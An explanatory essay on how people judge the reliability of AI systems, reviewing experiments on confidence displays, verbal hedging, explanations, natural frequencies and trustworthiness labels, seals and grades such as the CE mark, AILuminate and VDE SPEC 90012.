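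Reading a warning that a little blur could overturn the result didn't make participants more cautious. They still gave the system's predictions an average trust of about 73 out of 100. This may be because they couldn't act on the warning. A user at home could take a second photograph to see whether the score changed, but participants were looking at fixed pictures. Frank disclosure may also make a system look more honest, but the experiment didn't test either explanation.

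The cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. Ventura and colleagues divided the predictions into five sets of 15, with different numbers and kinds of error. The set a person saw explained 6.4% of the variation in trust ratings, and the introduction explained another 5.4%. For the distance between ratings and actual performance, the averages were 30.6% and 3.2%. Much of that larger gap may come from how they measured distance. They calculated most of the indicators separately for each set, so someone who answered "70" every time would look well calibrated on one set and badly calibrated on another.

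People's trust also didn't become more accurate over the 15 cases, probably because nobody told them which predictions were right. People using a network at home usually don't get that feedback either.

Participants' ratings of trust, trustworthiness and accuracy were almost the same, with correlations of 0.93 between trust and trustworthiness, 0.91 between trustworthiness and accuracy, and 0.87 between trust and accuracy. Researchers distinguish the three, but participants mostly rated one general impression three times. Some of this may be due to the format, which used three similar sliders for the same prediction. Still, a maker who publishes separate ratings for accuracy and trustworthiness can't assume users will read them as two different things.

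The experiment has other limits. The lesions belonged to strangers, and no participant had to decide whether to see a doctor. Two thirds of the participants had a university degree, so the general public might find the material harder. Each set included unusual cases by design, such as a confident mistake by the network, which a user with a dozen moles might never see.

Even a picture of a network's uncertainty can confuse users. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025) showed 196 German speakers information about networks that recognize handwritten digits. One group saw only accuracy percentages. The other also saw a map of the whole dataset, with dark areas where the network was certain and light areas where it was unsure or easy to attack. The map did not significantly increase participants' trust or their satisfaction with the explanation.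 Some participants liked it, but the background shading confused others.

In the same study, Newen and colleagues explained the difference between test and validation accuracy and then described two networks. One had 99% test accuracy and 80% validation accuracy, which suggested that it had memorized its examples. The other had 95% and 90%. Participants trusted the second network more, by about 0.7 standard deviations. Laypeople can evidently use percentages when somebody explains them and the comparison is simple.

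### Fluent wording and explanations

Most people encounter neural networks through chatbots, which usually give no confidence percentages, so users have to judge an answer by how it reads. This works reasonably well with people, since someone who knows little about tax law tends to hesitate or stay vague, but a language model can write a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one.

In 2025 Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people language models' answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, along with the models' explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. When people read the models' default explanations, they overestimated the models' accuracy. The models' internal probabilities also distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than people's estimates did. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The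 models are no longer current, but the effect of length doesn't depend on a particular model. A chatbot's internal probabilities can therefore be well calibrated without helping the people who read its text judge its answers.

Showing users why a network gave an answer may not help them judge whether to trust it. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, adding an explanation made people rely more on wrong answers as well as right ones. In a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people judged the tone of reviews and solved logic problems with an AI's help. Explanations again made them more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. The AI made their decisions more accurate, but adding explanations brought no further improvement over showing its confidence. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, explanations of how much each piece of information had contributed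 to a prediction had no noticeable effect on whether people trusted the model in the right cases.

Explanations can help people catch an AI's mistakes when they make its answers easier to check. In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues gave people mazes to solve with an AI that was sometimes wrong. On hard mazes, explanations made people less likely to accept wrong answers, provided that checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze. An accountant can check a chatbot's tax calculation this way if it shows each step, but a layperson can't use a saliency map to check an AI's diagnosis of a mole, because she doesn't know how to recognise a melanoma.

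Researchers who evaluate explanations by asking whether users trust the system more can reach the wrong conclusion. An explanation that raises trust in all answers, right or wrong, would do well in such a test even though it doesn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Formats that have helped

The best-tested remedy for a missing reference class is to replace percentages with counts of people. For the mole app, a maker could write, "Of 118 people who get this alarm, 19 have a melanoma and 99 do not." Psychologists call such counts natural frequencies when they come from following one group of people through a test. This wording makes the reference class clear and spares readers the arithmetic that percentages would require, which is combining the app's sensitivity, its false alarm rate and the frequency of melanoma.

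The effect can be large. In 1998, Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer gave 48 doctors problems of this kind, and the doctors got 10% right with probabilities and 46% right with natural frequencies. A 2017 meta-analysis by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs found lower rates of about 4% and 24%, which means that about three quarters of answers were still wrong with natural frequencies.

Expressing probabilities as counts, known as natural frequencies, seems to help by simplifying a calculation, and the advantage can disappear when there is nothing to calculate. In a 2011 trial by Steven Woloshin and Lisa Schwartz, people who read tables of drugs' benefits and harms understood percentages slightly better than natural frequencies. An app's maker might therefore use counts to explain what an alarm means and percentages to compare two versions of the app.

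Better understanding doesn't guarantee better decisions either. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, explained an AI system's accuracy by comparing it with something familiar. The comparison could make the figure easier to understand, but people didn't necessarily rely on the system more appropriately or make better decisions.

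For chatbots, the more natural remedy is to put the uncertainty into words. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions using an AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants agreed with them less often and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant. Steyvers and colleagues found that people judged a model's accuracy better when the wording of its explanations matched its internal confidence.

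Verbal hedges help users only if they appear on the answers that are more likely to be wrong. If a chatbot hedged every answer, users couldn't tell its reliable answers from its unreliable ones, just as with a network that always displays 70% confidence. Words are also vaguer than numbers. The UN's climate panel defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90%, but readers of its reports tend to take it to mean something much lower. In a 2014 study in 24 countries, David Budescu and colleagues found that people came closer to the intended meaning when the text gave the numerical range next to the words. A chatbot could do the same by writing "I'm fairly sure (about 8 in 10)", as long as its developer has checked that answers with this phrase are right about 80% of the time.

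Designers can also change when the user sees the answer. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI's advice, for instance by asking them to decide first. People accepted fewer wrong recommendations with these designs than with ordinary explanations. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this overreliance the most, so a company that chooses designs by user satisfaction would probably reject them.

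## Labels, grades and seals for the public

A public label reduces a company's control over what users see. An assessor tests the network or checks its maker's evidence, and the user sees the result as a mark, a letter or a few ratings, as on a washing machine or a packet of cereal. The user no longer has to interpret a calibration error, but must trust the assessor and know what the label covers.

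### Seals, grades and ratings by attribute

A seal shows only whether a product meets a minimum standard. Suppose a mole-checking app earns a seal by catching at least 80% of the melanomas in a test. Apps that catch 81% and 99% would carry the same seal. An app that catches 79% would get no seal, although it is hardly worse than the one that catches 81%.

A graded label rates products on a scale, such as A to E or the colours of a traffic light, so it could distinguish the app that catches 81% from the one that catches 99%. A label can also give each attribute, such as accuracy or privacy, its own grade, so users can look up whichever they care about.

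The formats also differ in what people can infer from a missing label. *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) points out that a missing voluntary seal is ambiguous, because the product may have failed the test or its maker may never have applied. A graded label avoids this problem if bad products carry one too. That probably requires a law, since a maker who expects a poor grade has no reason to volunteer for one.

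### Who grades what

The European Union's seal is the CE mark, which already appears on toys, machines and medical devices. Providers will have to put it on high-risk AI systems once the AI Act's postponed duties take effect. The mark means that a system meets the Act's requirements, which set no numerical threshold for accuracy or robustness. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as screening job applicants, providers check their own systems. Some medical devices need certification from an independent body.

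SkinVision had a CE mark as a medical device when the Basel hospital tested it, but it flagged far more lesions than the dermatologists did. A CE mark means that a product meets legal requirements, so this result doesn't show that the mark was a mistake. A layperson could easily assume, though, that the mark also means the app agrees with dermatologists.

AILuminate is a scheme for grading chatbots, introduced in December 2024 by MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities best known for measuring the speed of AI hardware. MLCommons sends each chatbot about 12,000 prompts, which it keeps secret so that developers can't train their models on them. The prompts are designed to draw out harmful answers in 12 categories, including violent crime, self-harm, privacy violations and specialized advice on subjects such as health and law. MLCommons uses a group of language models to judge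 which answers break its rules. The grade depends mostly on how the chatbot compares with a reference system based on small, openly available models. The last column of the table assumes, for illustration, that the reference system breaks the rules in 2% of its answers.

| Grade | Share of answers that break the rules | With a reference of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |
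| Very Good | less than half the reference system's share | 0.1% to 1% |
| Good | half to one and a half times the reference | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | one and a half to three times the reference | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | more than three times the reference | above 6% |

MLCommons runs the official test itself and publishes the grades. In the first round, no chatbot was graded Excellent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was graded Very Good and GPT-4o Good.

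The secret prompts and published thresholds make these grades hard to manipulate. But the grades measure how rarely a chatbot gives harmful answers, not how often its answers are right. A chatbot could earn "Very Good" even if it refused to discuss moles, so a user who asks about a mole would be wrong to treat the grade as a measure of the chatbot's medical knowledge.

In 2022, VDE, a German engineering association that writes technical standards, published VDE SPEC 90012, a scheme that rates products separately on transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. For each attribute, an assessor compares the product with written descriptions of better and worse practice and combines the results into a letter from A to G. The scheme has no pass mark. Many of the descriptions concern documentation and procedures, so a good letter for reliability does not necessarily mean a low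 measured error rate.

### Experiments with labels

Most experiments find that labels raise trust. For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 in Switzerland, chosen to match the census. A label made people more willing to trust and use AI in both low-stakes uses, such as music recommendations, and high-stakes ones, such as hiring, with a stronger effect when the stakes were high. In the interviews, a label could ease worries about privacy and data protection, but worries about how well the AI performs were harder to address.

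Pfeuffer tested a graded label on 100 German speakers in Germany and Austria. They saw 16 invented products, half smart fridges and half voice assistants, each with a computer-generated picture and an invented brand's logo. Twelve had a red, yellow or green traffic-light label, and four had none. Participants read that the colour showed how far a product met the EU expert group's seven requirements for trustworthy AI, but not how this was assessed. They rated their trust in each product, their acceptance of it and their intention to use it. All three ratings rose from red to yellow to green, and participants were also willing to pay more for a product with a better colour. The labels didn't change their opinion of the brands, and advertising slogans had no effect on their ratings of the products.

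Participants rated unlabelled products about the same as products with a yellow label. Pfeuffer interprets this as a bias and calls for mandatory graded labels. But a middle rating was a sensible guess in the experiment, because red, yellow and green appeared equally often and an unlabelled product could have been any of them. The same guess would be too high in a shop where labels are voluntary, because the makers of bad products would be the most likely to leave them off.

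*Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with a seal. In the first two, participants imagined applying for a job at a company that used an invented AI system, MyJob, to screen applicants. Some saw no seal, some saw a simple one, and in the second experiment some saw a detailed one that listed the EU's seven requirements. The third experiment used the detailed seal with a sample chosen to represent the UK population. It compared systems for hiring and university admissions with systems that recommend music and television series. The table shows how much the seal raised ratings on scales from 1 to 7. The figures for the third experiment are for music.

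| Experiment | Seal | Belief that the system is competent | Belief that it is honest and well-meaning | Intention to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (128 people) | simple | 0.95 | 0.84 | 1.10 |
| 2 (232 people) | simple | 2.06 | 1.53 | 2.21 |
| 2 (232 people) | detailed | 2.63 | 1.97 | 2.46 |
| 3 (846 people) | detailed | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.55 |

The seal's effect was consistently positive, but its size varied. The same simple seal on the same fictional system had about twice the effect in the second experiment as in the first, although the researchers recruited both groups through social media and direct messages. The best guide to the general public is the UK sample, where the seal raised the intention to use the system by only about half a point. De Almeida and colleagues found no significant difference in how much the seal raised trust when stakes were high and when they were low, whereas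 Scharowski and colleagues did.

The detailed seal raised trust about half a point more than the simple one did. It listed what the certificate covered, which may have reassured people. But the same list would appear on every certified system, so it did not show how well MyJob had met any of the seven requirements. A longer list of good qualities can therefore raise trust in the worst certified products as much as in the best.

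The third experiment also tested whether a seal on one system affects trust in others. People who had rated a certified system trusted an uncertified one less than people who had seen no certified system did. This seems to conflict with Pfeuffer's result, but the two experiments presented missing labels differently. De Almeida and colleagues told participants that the system had not received a certification label, which shops rarely do.

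A 2024 study by Magdalena Wischnewski and others found no general increase in trust from seals on AI systems, although trust did rise among participants who trusted the institution behind the seal (cited in Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues, *Bridging the Communication Gap*, 2025). An earlier version of *Bridging the Communication Gap* gives one possible explanation: labels help most when people find a system moderately trustworthy, and matter less when they already trust or distrust it strongly.

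People also disagree about how certification should work. OwnYourAI's *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?*, a summary written for businesses, describes interviews with 15 AI experts and 15 lay users. The lay users viewed certification more favourably than the experts did, and both groups preferred independent certifiers. Lay users wanted yearly checks, while experts wanted a check whenever the system was updated. The experts' preference makes sense when a company replaces its model every few months, because a yearly certificate would often apply to a version that users no longer have.

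### From more trust to appropriate trust

Labels make people's trust appropriate only if products with better labels perform better and people's trust rises roughly in step with performance. These experiments alone don't show that labels have this effect, though Pfeuffer comes close to claiming it by writing that labels help potential users calibrate their assessments of AI products.

Pfeuffer's experiment couldn't test either condition. The fridges and voice assistants didn't exist, so they had no actual performance to compare with people's trust, and she paired pictures, brands and labels at random. She designed it this way to study perceived trustworthiness separately from actual trustworthiness. The results show that people follow a coloured label when a researcher explains it to them. They would presumably follow a wrong label just as readily. MyJob didn't exist either, so the experiments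 by de Almeida and colleagues have the same limit.

More trust can also do harm. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) sets out two hypotheses: people with high trust in an AI assistant accept more of its wrong recommendations, and people with low trust reject more of its right ones. If both are right, a label that raised everybody's trust would lead people to reject fewer right recommendations but accept more wrong ones.

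An experiment could test whether labels make trust appropriate if it used real networks whose performance the researchers knew:

1. Choose two networks that do the same task, one right 95% of the time and the other right 70% of the time.
2. Assign each participant at random to one of the networks and one of four displays: no label, a seal that both networks have earned, grades that match the test results, or the same grades swapped.
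3. Have participants decide a series of cases with the network's help, and pay them for correct decisions. Don't tell them which answers were right, because home users rarely find out.
4. Record how often they accept right answers and wrong answers from each network, and how good their final decisions are.

The table shows invented results that such an experiment might produce.

| Display | Answers accepted from the better network | Answers accepted from the worse network | Average |
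|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Seal on both | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Correct grades | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Swapped grades | 60% | 90% | 75% |

Only the correct grades made people rely more on the better network than on the worse one. A researcher who looked only at the average would miss this and conclude that the seal worked and the correct grades did nothing. The worse network gives 30 wrong answers in every 100. If people accept right and wrong answers equally often, they would accept about 26 of those wrong answers with the seal, about 23 with no label and 18 with the correct grade. The swapped grades would show how much damage a mistaken or dishonest label could do.

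Even with the correct grade, users would still accept 18 wrong answers in 100, because the grade describes the network as a whole. To decide which answers to reject, they would also need information about each answer, such as a well-calibrated confidence score.

*Certified But Imperfect*, a 2026 experiment with 644 people, came closer to this design because it studied certification together with a system's reliability. According to a summary by OwnYourAI, participants who had not yet used a system gave it an average trust rating of 3.53 if it was certified and 3.19 if it was not. They were also slightly less vigilant towards certified systems, averaging 3.67 against 3.87. The gain in trust faded with use, which fits the finding by Yin and colleagues that observed accuracy can outweigh a stated figure. A home user of the mole app seldom learns whether it was right, so the extra trust and reduced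 vigilance might not fade.

### What a single grade hides

Suppose an assessor scores two apps that check moles for skin cancer from 0 to 1 on privacy, on robustness to bad photographs and on the share of melanomas they catch. The first app scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and the second scores 0.7 on all three. If the grade is based on the average, both apps get the same grade because both average 0.7, although the first misses seven in ten melanomas.

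Other formulas also lose information. Multiplying the three scores and taking the cube root penalizes uneven scores, but the uneven app would get 0.62 and the even one 0.70, which could still fall within the same grade. Using only the lowest score would separate them clearly, at 0.3 and 0.7. But an app that scored 0.3 on all three attributes would then get the same result as the uneven app, which scored 0.9 on two of them.

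AILuminate's overall grade could hide a weakness in the same way. Suppose each of the 12 categories has 1,000 prompts, and a chatbot gives 100 harmful answers about self-harm and none about anything else. Its overall share of harmful answers is 100 in 12,000, or 0.8%. If the reference share were 2%, the chatbot would be graded Very Good, although it fails one in ten prompts about self-harm, where a harmful answer can be fatal. MLCommons also publishes a grade for each category, so anyone who checked those would see the weakness.

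Fischer and colleagues used a prototype label that shows how much the choice of attributes matters. It looks like the EU's energy label, with one large letter and four smaller colour-coded ratings. Its software scores a network on each attribute relative to other networks and combines the scores using weights the user can adjust. The table gives the figures printed on the labels of two image networks.

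| | MobileNetV3Small | EfficientNetB4 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | A | C |
| Accuracy | 63.2% | 81.3% |
| Robustness to corrupted images | 59.3% | 68.4% |
| Energy per image | 0.61 watt-seconds | 1.64 watt-seconds |
| Running time | 1.29 seconds | 2.35 seconds |

MobileNetV3Small makes about twice as many mistakes and is less robust, but it gets the better grade because two of the four attributes concern efficiency and it is far ahead on both. The grade is reasonable for a company that has to process millions of unimportant pictures cheaply. It would be a poor guide for someone deciding whether to believe an answer, and that person couldn't see the problem from the letter alone.

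### How much people read

Printing every rating would solve this problem if people read and understood them. Fischer and colleagues showed their prototype to 16 people. They had invited complete novices too, but none applied, and most of the participants worked with AI or software. Even so, one thought "robustness" meant that a model seldom hallucinates, which is a problem with chatbots, not image classifiers. Another wondered what a green symbol meant for him, and several noticed the colours only when they saw a second label. Casual users would probably find the ratings even harder to understand.

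The participants valued the label mainly because it was quick to read. Hardly any of them had mentioned energy use when describing what they needed from AI, but after seeing the label they began to weigh it against accuracy. Whoever chooses the attributes a label shows therefore influences what buyers care about.

Supporters of a single grade reply that a detailed label is useless if nobody reads it, and research on other products gives good evidence for this. In 2011 Dan Graham and Robert Jeffery tracked the eyes of 203 people as they chose groceries on a screen. A third said they almost always looked at the calorie figure on nutrition labels, but only 9% did so in the experiment, and about 1% did so for other items such as fat and sugar. People pay even less attention to long documents. When Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to sign up for an invented social network,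 about three quarters skipped the privacy policy, and nearly all missed a clause in the terms of service that required them to hand over their first-born child.

Simple grades can also inform people better than detailed labels. In 2018 Manon Egnell and colleagues asked more than 12,000 people in 12 countries to rank foods by nutritional quality, before and after seeing one of five labels. Nutri-Score, a single letter from A to E, improved the rankings most, ahead of a label with separate traffic lights for fat, sugar and salt. However, Fischer and colleagues cite critics who consider the evidence insufficient to show that Nutri-Score works. The task also suited a single grade because the researchers had a standard for ranking the foods, whereas Pfeuffer argues that objective criteria for grading the trustworthiness of AI products don't yet exist.

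A label can combine the two formats, as the prototype does, with a letter that everyone sees, a few ratings below it and a code to scan for more. For a product with one clear purpose, the assessor could also cap the letter whenever an essential score is low. If a mole app that misses more than one melanoma in ten could get no better than a D, users who read only the letter would have some protection against the app that misses seven in ten. A cap would be far harder to set for a general chatbot than for a mole app, because it has to reflect what the product is for.
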